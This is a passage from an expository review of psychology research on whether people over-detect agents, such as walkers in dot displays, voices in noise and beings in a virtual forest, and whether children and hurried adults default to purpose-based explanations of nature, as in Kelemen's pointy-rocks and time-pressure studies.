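Maij, van Schie and van Elk ran six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, participants watched white dots moving on a black screen and said whether they saw a person walking. On half the trials, 12 of the dots marked the joints of a walking figure, and on the rest those 12 dots were scattered around the screen. A further 48 to 192 dots made the figure harder to see. In another experiment, people listened for a voice in white noise. Participants in all six experiments lost nothing by a wrong answer, whether they detected something that wasn't there or missed something that was.

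The experimenters counted both kinds of mistake so that they could separate a person's skill at the task from a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no". They also tried to frighten the participants, since missing an agent should be most harmful in danger. Some saw pictures of snakes and guns before the dots, some heard horror music, and some wore virtual-reality goggles that showed them a dark basement.

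No experiment found that fear reliably changed participants' bias towards saying that an agent was present or absent. In all five experiments that asked whether a person was there, participants were biased towards saying that nobody was, the opposite of what one would expect from HADD. Across the experiments, they reported an agent on about a quarter of the trials without one, but these false alarms were too few, compared with their misses, to call their detection hyperactive.

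The remaining experiment is the best evidence for oversensitivity. Thirty-seven people watched short clips of moving shapes and judged whether the movement was intentional. They said it was in 96 per cent of the clips where, for example, one shape chased another, 10 per cent of those where shapes bounced around mechanically, and 55 per cent of those where shapes moved randomly. Even so, the overall tendency to see intentions was close to zero. The random clips were also not quite random, because the shapes could never touch, and shapes that always miss each other may seem to be doing so on purpose.

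The results on fear are weaker than they look. The participants were not very frightened, and one set of threatening pictures made them no more anxious than pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches did. The experimenters planned sample sizes that could detect only a large effect. The threat also had nothing to do with the task, whereas someone walking in a dark wood fears whatever made the noise.

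Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, corrected this last fault in a study whose methods and analysis they had registered in advance. Participants walked through a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and pressed a button whenever they thought they had detected one of the "beings" said to live there, though there were none. The experimenters told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, and led both to expect the same number.

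Among the 199 people in the analysis, those who expected hostile beings reported 4.89 on average and the others 3.08. If fear had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just over the usual 5 per cent limit. A further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. So the study leaves open whether fear has a modest effect.

People who reported more anxiety also pressed the button more often. However, they filled in the anxiety form after the walk, so hearing something in the fog may have caused the anxiety. Sounds caused most of the detections. Some participants mistook the footsteps of their own virtual body for somebody else's. Others were sure that something was following them and hiding whenever they turned around.

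### Finding the agent one expects

Everyone in that forest expected to meet someone, and that expectation is why they thought they had, according to the account Andersen (2019) proposed to replace the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD). The account builds on predictive processing, a general theory that the brain constantly guesses what is out there and corrects its guesses against the senses. A listener in a reputedly haunted house weighs how likely a voice was before any sound came and how much better a voice explains the sound than the wind does. If the sound is clear, the better explanation wins whatever the listener expected. If a voice and the wind explain the sound about equally well, the listener relies on prior expectation alone.

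Suppose one listener thinks there is a 75 per cent chance of hearing a voice (odds of 3 to 1) and another thinks the chance is 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3). If they hear a sound that a voice is 20 times as likely as the wind to make, both should multiply their odds by 20. The first listener becomes 98 per cent sure of a voice and the second 87 per cent, so they nearly agree. If a voice and the wind are equally likely to make the sound, their estimates stay at 75 and 25 per cent.

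If Andersen is right, people have no inborn bias towards detecting agents, but detect ones who aren't there when they strongly expect them and can't see or hear clearly. Religions create both conditions by telling people where to expect spirits and by holding rituals in dim, smoky or echoing places. Andersen and three colleagues tested the theory in the virtual forest that the later study copied. They told some participants that they had a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one being and others that they had a 5 per cent chance. Participants reported more beings when they expected them, and more in mist than in clear weather.

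That experiment could measure only false alarms, because there were no agents in the forest to miss. A merely oversensitive detector and one that follows expectation can both produce false alarms, but only expectation should also make people miss agents who are really there. Szymanek, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection*, therefore played blindfolded participants recordings of a forest at night, half of which contained a man pronouncing a made-up word. The experimenters told one group that 75 per cent of the recordings contained a voice and the other that 25 per cent did.

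The analysis covered 104 people, and expectations had the clearest effect in recordings with added noise. Each participant heard 30 noisy recordings with a voice and 30 without. Those who expected many voices falsely reported a voice in an average of 5.8 recordings, compared with 2.4 for those who expected few. Those who expected few missed an average of 11.6 real voices, compared with 7.7 for those who expected many. Participants made more than twice as many misses as false alarms in the noisy recordings. They made somewhat more false alarms than misses in the clear ones, but HADD is supposed to have its effect when the evidence is ambiguous.

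Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, got a similar result with 74 people and the walking figures made of dots. A figure again appeared in half the trials, but the experimenters told people it would be 75 or 25 per cent of them. Those told 75 per cent said "yes" more readily, and the gap between the groups was widest when the most stray dots surrounded the figure. Overall, more stray dots made people lean further towards "no", whereas an alarm built for uncertain conditions should make them lean towards "yes".

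A weakness of these studies is that someone who can't tell whether a recording contains a voice, but believes that three in four do, is most likely to be right by answering "yes", even if they heard nothing. Szymanek and his co-authors think it unlikely that participants were simply complying with the instructions, because expectation mattered more in noise. But someone who was only guessing would also rely more on the stated odds in noise. In the 2026 experiment, the false percentages had almost no effect on the 26 people who had guessed its purpose by the halfway point. The instructions seem to have influenced only people who believed them, and it is unclear whether those people perceived more walkers or only reported more.

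Andersen's account also doesn't explain where belief in gods first came from. If people think they meet ghosts because they have heard that a house is haunted, somebody must have started the story. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen suggest that growing up among other people and animals may teach everyone to expect agents in general. This could explain why people easily mistake something in the woods for a stranger, but not why anyone would think that somebody caused a drought.

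In *The places of agency detection and predictive processing*, a defence of HADD, the philosopher A. R. Atkinson (2024) argues that researchers have used HADD both to explain how religion began and to explain what sustains belief in people who already have a religion, and that much of the dispute comes from confusing the two uses. Evidence about present-day believers may bear only on the second use. For example, even if believers today detect no more false agents than anyone else, HADD could still have produced the first beliefs in spirits. Atkinson concludes that the error-management argument supports both uses.

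The distinction is sound, but it protects HADD less than Atkinson hopes. As Willard and Russell-Wilks reply, both uses require people to over-detect agents, and most experiments have not found that they do. A defender could say that our ancestors had the bias and we have lost it, but evidence for or against this would be hard to find. In *Testing the enactive model of agency detection*, Szymanek and van Elk (2024) criticise the proponent of a related theory for circular reasoning, because he or she explains religion by people's readiness to detect agents and then counts the universality of religion as evidence for that readiness. The same objection applies to anyone who treats the existence of gods in every culture as evidence for HADD.

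### Familiar minds, control and company

HADD and Andersen's theory are both about mistaken perception, but much anthropomorphism involves no such mistake. A man who says that his computer hates him can see that it is a computer. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory that covers such cases. They argued first that people know what it is like to be a person but not what it is like to be a computer or a storm, so they reason about unfamiliar things by using what they know about themselves. They should do this less as they learn how a thing works.

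Epley and his colleagues added two motives. People want to predict and control what happens around them, and treating a thing as a person offers a way to do both, because people know how to bargain with, soothe or threaten each other. People also want company, and those who have too little may look for it in a pet, a gadget or a god. On this theory, the tendency to see minds should vary from person to person and from day to day, whereas there is no obvious reason why a detector that evolved to guard against predators would respond to loneliness.

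In 2010, Waytz, Carey Morewedge and others tested whether a wish for control leads people to see minds in things. They found that people whose computers gave them more trouble were more inclined to think the computers had minds, and that describing a gadget as unpredictable made people rate it as more human-like. Maij and colleagues cite two findings that point the same way. Players in a bargaining game more often thought they were facing a human rather than a computer when the outcome was bad for them. In another study, people saw more intention in threatening events, such as a volcanic eruption, than in harmless ones, such as a sunset. Either fear or a wish for control could explain these last two findings, so they do not show which motive is responsible.

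The evidence on loneliness began with a 2008 study by Epley, Scott Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo. Lonelier people in the study attributed more human traits, such as a will of their own, to gadgets like an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. The researchers also made some participants feel lonely, for instance by telling them that a personality test predicted a solitary future. These participants reported more belief in supernatural agents than people given a happier prediction.

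Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci repeated the gadget study in 2016 with 178 people and again found the link with loneliness. They also ran an experiment in which they reminded some people of a close and supportive relationship, and these people attributed fewer human traits to the gadgets. This suggests that a wish for company is one cause of the tendency to treat gadgets as human. Worry about being abandoned by others predicted this tendency better than loneliness did.

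In a trial that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano reported in 2025, 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. People with a stronger desire to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human-like. But unlike an alarm clock, a chatbot answers in fluent sentences, so users had much better reason to see it that way, however much they wanted to connect. The link is also a correlation, since people can't be randomly assigned to want company.

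Nearly all this evidence consists of ratings, which people can intend as a joke or a figure of speech. Someone who says that an alarm clock has a will of its own may not believe it, just as Heider and Simmel's viewers didn't believe that a triangle was in love. Effects on belief in God or ghosts are harder to explain this way, but fewer studies have looked for them. The wish for company also doesn't explain the case of the captain's brother well. Loneliness might draw someone to a loving god or a guardian spirit, but it is unlikely to make him see a mind in the storm that drowned his family.

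### Minds as explanations

Willard and Russell-Wilks leave out the wish for company and build on the first two parts of the theory, the familiarity of minds and the wish to predict and influence. They think the search for an agent detector was a mistake from the start. Many gods have no body that anyone could see, and believers care about what their gods think and want. Seeing a face in a cloud doesn't by itself lead people to believe the cloud has thoughts, and they correct that kind of illusion within about a quarter of a second. Someone who took a rustle for a predator would do better to run than to consider what it was thinking.

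On this view, people create supernatural agents through slow, deliberate thinking. When something important happens, such as a drought, an illness or an unusually violent storm, and nobody knows the cause, people prefer a doubtful explanation to none. They use the kind they know best and suppose that somebody is angry. This also gives them something to do, because they may be able to prevent the next storm if they can work out what pleases the angry mind. Later generations answer further questions about it with rules, rituals and stories, and the guess gradually becomes a religion.

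The weather will sometimes seem to confirm the guess, and occasionally a rule works for reasons nobody knows. Willard and Russell-Wilks imagine a village that blames an illness on a spirit that likes cleanliness. The villagers clean their houses and fewer fall ill, so they have good reason to keep believing in the spirit.

Much of the evidence comes from anthropology and history. Bronisław Malinowski reported that fishermen in the western Pacific performed more ritual before deep-sea fishing, where success depended heavily on luck, than before safer kinds. On one recent account, rainmaking rituals in China declined because people learned a different explanation of rain, not because anyone showed that the rituals failed. A 2023 comparison of 114 societies by Joshua Conrad Jackson and others found that supernatural explanations were more common for natural events than for social ones. A theory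 based on detecting agents has trouble explaining this, because a war involves more visible agents than a drought. The finding makes sense if people look for unseen minds mainly when they cannot find anyone else to hold responsible.

Their best-known case fits the theory less neatly. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa, described how a granary collapsed on the people beneath it. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they blamed witchcraft because termites did not explain why the granary fell at that moment and on those people. A better understanding of granaries would therefore not have replaced the witchcraft explanation. Willard and Russell-Wilks accept this, and argue that people want several kinds of explanation at once. Science has replaced spirits as the explanation for disease, but it has no satisfying answer to someone who asks "why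 me?" This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can now explain both why religion retreats as science advances and why it doesn't.

Their claims about effort are also in some tension. They argue that reasoning about beliefs and desires takes mental work, which agrees with the evidence that people can recognize a goal without attributing any thoughts. But they also say that people resort to minds as explanations because social reasoning is intuitive. Both could be true if it is easy to think "somebody is angry" and hard to work out who, why and what to do about it. In that case, they would have shown that building a religion takes effort, but it would remain open whether first suspecting that somebody is angry does too.

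A need for explanation doesn't always lead people to a mind, either. Willard and Russell-Wilks mention karma, which explains good and bad fortune without anyone handing it out. Their theory also explains little about why participants felt something following them through the virtual fog. The participants had no puzzling event to explain until they heard the footsteps, and what they heard seems to have depended on what they expected. Andersen's account may well explain how people come to sense ghosts, while Willard and Russell-Wilks's explains how they come to believe in storm gods.

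Willard and Russell-Wilks offer no experiment of their own, so the next step is to find situations in which the rival theories lead to different results. One test would be to give people noisy sights or sounds without mentioning agents. A reviewer of the hostile-forest study suggested adding a group like this, with almost no instructions, as a baseline. Some of the recordings should contain real agents, and missing an agent should carry the same penalty as reporting one that isn't there. If HADD exists, these people should still lean towards "yes". If expectation is the cause, they should have no fixed lean, and the experimenters should be able to push them either way. If Willard and Russell-Wilks are right, people should see hardly any minds in noise alone, because nothing in it needs explaining.

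Another test would give people something to explain. Szymanek and van Elk propose having participants gather fruit in a virtual landscape where an intruder could interfere. An experimenter could occasionally make the fruit vanish and tell only some participants about a mechanical cause, such as a fault in the program. If people imagine intruders to explain events, they should suspect one less when they know about the fault, and most when the loss matters and they cannot predict it. If they have an oversensitive detector, their suspicion should not depend on losing fruit. If loneliness is the cause, lonely participants should be readier than others to imagine company, whether or not any fruit disappears.

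The two explanations differ most in what they predict about mental effort. Experimenters could ask half the participants to remember a long number while they explain what happened. If people invent minds by careful reasoning, the participants remembering the number should invent fewer. If people see minds first and then reason them away, those participants should invent more. Nobody seems to have run this test on storm gods, but similar tests have been done on judgements of purpose. Willard and Russell-Wilks themselves note that adults accept more purposes in nature when distraction keeps them from reconsidering. That looks more like a habit people have to suppress than a conclusion they work to reach, although agreeing that rain has a purpose is easier than inventing a god who sends it.

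## Is purpose the default way of explaining nature?

The psychologist Deborah Kelemen thinks that people see purposes in all of nature by default, and that adults normally keep this habit in check. She calls her theory promiscuous teleology and thinks the habit grows out of people's understanding of intentions. People could have the habit even if she is wrong about where it comes from.

Kelemen uses "default" to mean an explanation that people start with and return to unless they suppress it. On her account, young children accept that a river exists for something as readily as they accept that a chair does. At school they learn about rainfall and erosion and stop explaining rivers this way, but the new knowledge only suppresses the old habit. A geologist would still feel some pull towards the idea that a rock is pointy for a purpose, and would have to overrule it.

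Whether schooling replaces the habit of explaining nature by purpose or only suppresses it can be tested, because overruling a habit takes time, attention and knowledge. If schooling only suppresses the habit, geologists who are rushed, or who have lost their knowledge to illness, should tend to give purposes when they make mistakes. If schooling replaces it, rushing should lead to more mistakes of every kind. Purposes given by people who never learned the right answer are weaker evidence of the habit, because those people may only be guessing.

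Kelemen also distinguished a weak and a strong version of the idea. In the weak version, children offer a purpose only as a stopgap when someone asks them why, and otherwise think of rocks as just rocks. In the strong version, they think of natural things as designed, so a river too dirty for animals to drink from seems as broken as a refrigerator that no longer cools. Nearly all the experiments ask people to judge explanations, so they mostly test the weak version.

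The psychologist Frank Keil proposed the main rival theory, which Kelemen calls selective teleology. In this theory, even young children look for functions in artefacts and in the parts of living things, but not in rocks or rivers. Keil and Kelemen agree on how educated adults will answer but disagree on how young children will.

### Emeralds, plants and pointy rocks

Keil tested his idea in 1992 by showing children either a plant or an emerald and asking why it was green. They could choose a physical answer, that tiny parts mix together to make the colour, or a functional one, that being green "helps there be more of them". Second graders, who are about eight, preferred the functional answer for plants and the physical answer for emeralds. Kindergarteners had no clear preference.

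In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), Kelemen pointed out a flaw in the wording. People often say that something "helps" a plant or is "better for" it, but they rarely talk about emeralds that way, so the children may have matched this wording to living things without thinking about purposes. The kindergarten result is also a problem for Keil's view, because if the selective tendency is there from the start, the youngest children should show it most clearly.

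Kelemen began with preschool children. In *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children* (1999), she showed 22 photographs of things such as a clock, a lion and a cloud to 16 children aged four and five and 16 undergraduates. A puppet asked what each thing and its parts were for. So that nobody would feel obliged to invent an answer, the experimenter explained that the puppet sometimes asked silly questions that had no answer, and had the participants practise telling it so. The adults gave functions mainly to artefacts and to parts of animals. The children gave functions to almost everything, saying for example that mountain peaks were "to climb" and lions were "for walking".

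A child who says that mountains are for climbing may only mean, correctly, that people climb them. That use doesn't explain why mountains exist, just as sheltering boats doesn't explain why a cove exists. Kelemen therefore had other participants listen to two characters disagree. One said that a tiger is made for something, such as walking or being seen at a zoo, and the other said that these are just things a tiger can do. Adults agreed with the second character about whole animals and natural objects, but children tended to think that things of all kinds are made for something. So children who say that mountains are for climbing probably mean more than that people climb them.

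In the pointy-rocks study, Kelemen repeated Keil's choice between two answers with neutral wording and slightly older children. The participants were 16 undergraduates and 16 children from each of three school grades, with average ages of about seven, eight and ten. They saw four prehistoric animals, each paired with something from its surroundings: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. The experimenter asked, for example, why the rocks were so pointy. Everyone could choose the physical answer, that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The other answer was that the rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and break them, for half the participants, or so that itchy animals could scratch against them, for the other half.

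The seven-year-olds chose the purpose-based answer for 71 per cent of the questions about rocks, ponds, sand and stones, the eight-year-olds for 75 per cent, the ten-year-olds for 57 per cent and the adults for 11 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Every child in the two younger groups chose a purpose-based answer at least once, but 11 of the 16 adults never did.

Kelemen wondered whether the children had taken the task for a game of make-believe. In a second study with new participants, the experimenter first used pictures to explain scientists' view that clouds form when water vapour rises and cools, then asked the children to think like a scientist. The figures hardly changed for the two younger groups of children (68 and 72 per cent) or for the adults (11 per cent). The ten-year-olds fell from 57 to 44 per cent, but across all ages the two studies did not differ reliably. In *British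 and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world* (2003), Kelemen found the same broad preference among children in London.

Both studies are hard to reconcile with selective teleology, but the groups were small and some results differed between the studies. In the first study, the seven-year-olds chose purposes for an animal's body only about half the time, less often than for rocks. Neither theory predicts this. The ten-year-olds favoured purposes that served animals over purposes that served the rock or sand itself. Neither pattern appeared in the second study.

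The answer options may also have made children more likely to choose a purpose. "Bits of stuff piled up" might explain why there is a rock, but it hardly explains why the rock is pointy, whereas a pointy shape could at least keep animals off. A child could therefore choose the purpose as the better of two poor answers, without preferring purposes in general.

### When nobody offers a purpose

One way to answer that objection is to let children explain things in their own words, as Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise did in *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations* (2018). They also reasoned that if children prefer explanations based on purpose by default, they should learn them more easily than other explanations.

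They introduced 60 children, mostly aged four and five, to a pond, a cave, a star, a mountain and an island on an imaginary planet called Bizorm. A third of the children heard a purpose for each, for example that caves there are very dark so that animals can hide in them. Another third heard a mechanism, for example that the caves have no holes for light to shine through. The rest heard only "Wow, look at this!" Afterward, the experimenters asked about new examples of the same five things, and then about five things on Earth, including thunder and a canyon.

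Children taught mechanisms learned them about as well as other children learned purposes. On questions about Bizorm, children taught purposes gave 2.9 more purposes, out of a possible five, than untrained children did, and children taught mechanisms gave 2.3 more mechanisms. The difference between these gains could easily be chance. On questions about Earth, the gains were 0.7 purposes and 1.0 mechanisms, again with no reliable difference. Kelemen's lesson about clouds may have failed because it gave only one example, while the children here heard five.

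The untrained children's answers are more informative. When the experimenters asked them why the thunder was so loud or the canyon so deep, they gave an average of 2.4 mechanisms and only 0.35 purposes for the five things on Earth. Their other answers mostly described the picture or repeated the question. If purpose were the first explanation that occurs to a four-year-old, it should have turned up more often. The count of mechanisms is generous, though, because it includes the answer "Because you dug it so deep", which says that someone made the canyon deep but doesn't give a purpose.

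Lombrozo and colleagues then asked all the children to choose between a purpose and a mechanism, and their choices came out almost even. Many children switched from one kind of explanation to the other, and the researchers suspect that the second question itself prompted this. They also warn that finding no difference does not rule out a small bias towards purposes, which a study with 20 children in each group could have missed. Small biases can grow as people pass ideas on.

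They cite another result that fits Keil better. In 2006 Marissa Greif and colleagues let preschool children ask their own questions about unfamiliar animals and artefacts. The children sometimes asked what an artefact was for, but never what an animal was for.

People don't always give fewer purposes when they answer open questions instead of choosing between set answers. For her 2003 paper, Kelemen asked college-educated adults to write down why monkeys exist or why thunderstorms occur. The Americans gave purposes for 53 per cent of the animals and 23 per cent of the non-living things, and the British gave about half as many. When American undergraduates chose between two answers, they picked purposes for 11 per cent of non-living things, which is about half the American figure for open questions and close to the British one. Kelemen thinks the Americans are more careful when a task feels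 like a quiz.

The wording of the question therefore matters a good deal. A puppet that asks what a mountain is for suggests that it might be for something, even if children are allowed to call the question silly, whereas "Why is the canyon so deep?" doesn't suggest a purpose. The studies give good evidence that young children accept purposes where educated adults do not. There is weaker evidence that children prefer these explanations, as they would have to if purpose were their default.

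### Adults in a hurry

Kelemen's claim about adults is bolder, because educated adults already know better answers. In 2009 she and Evelyn Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether statements on a screen were good or bad explanations. Some statements gave a purpose where science recognises none, for example that earthworms tunnel underground to aerate the soil. Others were controls with an obvious answer, for example that cars have horns to illuminate dark roads. One group had 3.2 seconds for each statement, another had five, and a third had no time limit.

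The students with a time limit accepted more of the unwarranted purposes but made no more mistakes on the controls. Rottman and colleagues (2017), who found a similar effect among adults in China, explain that time pressure interrupts careful thought and makes it harder to hold back a first reaction, so it should reveal what people think before they reflect.

Undergraduates may not know much about soil, so Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested people who should know more in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). Physicists, chemists and geologists from leading American universities judged statements as true or false, either within 3.2 seconds or at their own pace. Undergraduates and other adults of about the scientists' age did the same.

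The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purposes than the other two groups, but they also accepted more when hurried. Across the study, hurried people accepted about 14 percentage points more of the unwarranted purposes than unhurried people, but were only about three points less accurate on the controls.

A second experiment found that humanities scholars were no more inclined than the scientists to accept purpose-based explanations of nature. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the scholars also accepted fewer than college students did. Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that long education of any kind reduces the tendency, but that training in science does not reduce it further. If learning how nature works replaced purposes with causes, we would expect scientists to accept fewer such explanations than humanities scholars, because scientists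 have learned far more about nature.

A less dramatic explanation is that people who spend many years at university may become good at spotting dubious statements on any subject. The statements in this research also cover subjects from rocks to earthworms, and a physicist may know no more about earthworms than a historian does. To separate the effect of knowledge from that of general caution, an experimenter could compare geologists' answers about rocks with their answers about worms.

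### Do hurried people accept anything?

Someone with three seconds to judge a sentence may say "true" to whatever sounds plausible. The earlier studies included control sentences to rule this out, and hurried people still rejected most of the false ones. But Kelemen and Rosset's students ticked their answers on paper, so they could take a little longer after the sentence had left the screen. The controls were also so easy that people could get them wrong only in extreme haste.

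Roberts, Handley and Polito examined the method in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* (2022), with 273 people recruited online and 250 Australian students. Each participant judged 98 statements, of which 28 gave unwarranted purposes, 35 were plainly true and 35 were plainly false. The false ones included wrong causes, such as that pebbles have rounded edges because they are little, and wrong purposes, such as that houses have doorbells to make dogs bark. Hurried participants had 3.2 seconds to judge each statement.

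The table shows the average share of statements accepted by people who passed the study's checks. The last column shows how many times larger the odds of acceptance were for the hurried group. For example, an acceptance rate of 60 per cent means odds of three to two.

| Participants | Type of statement | Accepted without a limit | Accepted in a hurry | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
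| Online | Unwarranted purpose | 38% | 55% | 2.0 |
| Online | Plainly false | 5% | 14% | 3.1 |
| Students | Unwarranted purpose | 39% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Students | Plainly false | 5% | 15% | 3.4 |

Hurry raised people's acceptance of purposes by about twice as many percentage points as their acceptance of false statements, but it raised the odds of accepting false statements more. Roberts and colleagues also divided each change by how much people normally differ from one another, and again the effect on false statements was larger. People varied a great deal in how many purposes they accepted but very little in how many plainly false statements they accepted, so even a small change there was relatively large. The researchers conclude that hurry makes people accept false statements in general, and that the method gives no evidence of hidden beliefs about purpose.

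Whether hurry especially increases people's acceptance of purposes depends on the scale used to measure the change, and no scale is obviously correct for comparing a statement that 38 per cent of people accept with one that 5 per cent accept. Earlier studies that compared percentage points have the same problem. The method has not shown that hurried people lean towards purposes in particular, but Roberts and colleagues have not ruled it out.

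Better controls could settle whether hurry increases belief in purposes in particular. Experimenters would need false explanations that mention no purpose but that unhurried people accept about as often as they accept unwarranted purposes. A good candidate is that summer is warm because the Earth is closest to the Sun then. If hurry increased belief in that as much as in the claim that earthworms tunnel to aerate the soil, its effect would not be specific to purposes.

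In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested educated adults on statements from many sciences. The adults were slower and less accurate when science contradicted a childhood idea, as with the Earth going round the Sun, than when the two agreed, as with the Moon going round the Earth. This supports Kelemen's view that schooling suppresses early ideas without replacing them, but it also suggests that explaining nature by purpose may be just one of many early ideas that survive.

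Roberts and colleagues also tested an assumption behind the method. If people accept a purpose by reflex and must override that reflex to reject it, rejecting should take longer. Among people without a time limit, the two took about the same time. The online group averaged 4.5 seconds to reject an unwarranted purpose and 4.4 to accept one, and the students averaged 4.8 and 4.9. These people could ponder a statement before accepting it, which may have hidden some quick reactions. Even so, the result counts against the idea that the purpose always comes first. The researchers suggest that an educated adult may have both explanations ready from the start, without needing to suppress either one.

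Another of their findings, however, suggests that the effect of hurry is larger than it looks. Researchers who use this method usually leave out people who get too many controls wrong or miss too many deadlines. In the student experiment, that removed 76 of the hurried participants and only six of the others. The people removed did worse on puzzles that tempt the reader with a quick wrong answer. In one puzzle, two ages add up to 28 and one person is 20 years older than the other. Many people answer that the younger is eight, but the right answer is four. People who do badly on such puzzles tend to accept more purposes, so leaving them out probably lowered the number of purposes the hurried group accepted.

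In both samples, people who did badly on the puzzles also accepted more plainly false statements. The link with the puzzles may therefore reflect careful reading as much as any effort to hold back a belief in purposes, although it is sometimes offered as independent evidence that people must do so.

Hurry fairly reliably leads people to accept more unwarranted purposes, whatever the cause. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, found this again in an analysis of 157 American students, who judged nine statements giving unwarranted purposes, mixed with 21 control statements. Some students had two seconds to answer, and others had to wait ten seconds before answering. The hurried students accepted an average of 5.86 of the nine, compared with 4.52 for the others. The analysis covers only those nine statements, so it can't show whether the hurried students were also readier to accept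 other falsehoods.

Roberts and colleagues cite one experiment, by Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), as an exception to the usual pattern. Liquin and Lombrozo argue that people judge a purpose partly by how well a thing's form suits it. This could also explain why hurried people reject the claim that cars have horns to light the road, which horns can't do, but accept that earthworms tunnel to aerate the soil, which their tunnels do.

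### A benefit or a cause?

Someone who agrees that earthworms tunnel "to aerate" the soil may mean only that earthworms help the soil, which is true, though the wording is slightly loose. If so, the studies of hurried adults would measure how people use "in order to", and people would use it less carefully when rushed.

Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey examined what adults mean by such explanations in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (2006). They found that adults accepted a purpose only when it had helped to bring the thing about. This suggests that adults who have time to think see a purpose as more than a useful side effect, though the same may not be true of people who have only three seconds to read a sentence.

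Some of the control statements, though included for another reason, bear on this objection because they present a real effect as a purpose. Doorbells do make dogs bark, and noses do support glasses, an example from a shorter version of the questionnaire. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, gave this version to 306 people in Britain without a time limit, and only four got more than a fifth of the controls wrong. People who read "in order to" as "with the result that" should have accepted statements like these, so few people can have read it that way throughout.

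The controls are less helpful if people read the phrase as "with the *useful* result that". Barking dogs are not much of a benefit, and although supporting glasses is one, everyone knows that noses came before glasses, whereas few people have thought about whether soil or worms came first. A proper test would need many false purposes that describe real benefits and that people don't immediately reject for other reasons.

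Davenport and Coley tried to put some of their students in a teleological frame of mind. The students read a short text about what teleology is and where it is and isn't appropriate, then made up purposes of their own, for example for the husks on corn. But they then accepted fewer unwarranted purposes than students who had read something unrelated, an average of 4.66 out of nine compared with 5.55. The researchers think the text corrected the students by making them notice this kind of mistake.

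Reading one page led students to accept nearly one in nine fewer purposes, so some of the agreement may have come from not knowing how strictly to take the question. But students who read it still accepted about half of the statements. The page seemed to work about as well for hurried students as for the others, although the study could easily have missed a difference. If it worked by making people reconsider their first answers, it should have helped less when they had no time to do so.

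### When knowledge fades

Alzheimer's disease gives a different kind of test, because it damages knowledge that a person once had. Lombrozo and Zaitchik described this approach in a short 2006 report, *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, and published a fuller study with Kelemen in 2007. Patients and healthy adults judged explanations of natural things. Unlike the healthy adults, the patients tended to prefer explanations based on purpose for many kinds of thing.

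A general readiness to say "true" can't easily explain this result, because preferring one explanation means rejecting the other. The study therefore avoids the main weakness of the experiments on hurry. Like the pointy-rocks study, however, it measures a preference that depends on how good each answer is. Alzheimer's disease also harms memory, attention and language, so a patient might choose "so that plants can drink" because it is easier to follow than an account of condensation. Making both kinds of answer equally long and simple would help to rule this out.

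The result also fits two accounts of what the disease does. It may remove the knowledge that had been holding back a lifelong habit of explaining nature by purpose, as Kelemen thinks. Or it may leave patients without an answer, so they make one up from what they still know, including much about what people do and why. On the second account, purpose is a fallback for people who lack a better explanation. That would also fit the young children, and the Romanian Roma adults in Casler and Kelemen (2008), *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, among whom those with little schooling accepted more purposes in nature.

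Only the scientists' errors clearly require the stronger account, because they had the better explanation and still accepted false ones based on purpose. That result depends on the comparison with easy controls that Roberts and colleagues have questioned. The most direct way to restore it would be to repeat the experiment with physicists and geologists, using statements from their own fields and equally tempting false statements that don't involve purpose.

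## Does the habit of seeing purposes come from reading minds?

Someone can agree that rain falls so that plants can drink without supposing that anybody arranged it. Kelemen thinks the habit of seeing purposes in nature is a by-product of understanding people, and that it leads children to suppose that somebody designed the natural world. Evidence that children accept purposes in nature is not enough to support this. She also has to show that the purposes come from what children know about people, and that children connect them with a maker.

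### From spoons to clouds

Kelemen's *Are Children "Intuitive Theists"?* describes how children might come to see purposes in nature. Infants see that people act to reach goals. They then notice that people use things to reach those goals, such as a spoon for eating. Later they treat the goal as belonging to the spoon itself, which is for eating even when nobody is holding it. As they watch people draw, cook and build, they learn that somebody made the spoon so that people could eat with it. When they wonder about clouds and mountains, which they don't know how to explain, they fall back on the same explanation, that somebody made them for a purpose.

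Kelemen calls a child who reaches this point an intuitive theist, someone who assumes that a non-human "somebody" designed natural things for a purpose. She doesn't claim that such a child has religious feelings or has thought much about God. Her idea revises one from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who argued in 1929 that young children think people made everything, because they cannot yet conceive of physical causes. Later research showed that even infants expect physical causes and that preschool children know people don't make oceans. Kelemen keeps Piaget's view that children think someone made the natural world, but replaces the human maker with a non-human one.

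The experiments with the jumping circle gave strong evidence that infants recognise goals. There is also good evidence that children of about three think an artefact is for one particular thing, but researchers disagree about when children understand that its maker's intention determines what it is for. In 2003 Gil Diesendruck, Lori Markson and Paul Bloom pointed out to three-year-olds that two objects had the same shape. Children stopped treating the objects as the same kind of thing when they heard that the makers had intended them for different uses, but not when they heard only what the objects could be used for. In other experiments, children didn't reason from the maker's intention until they were six or seven.

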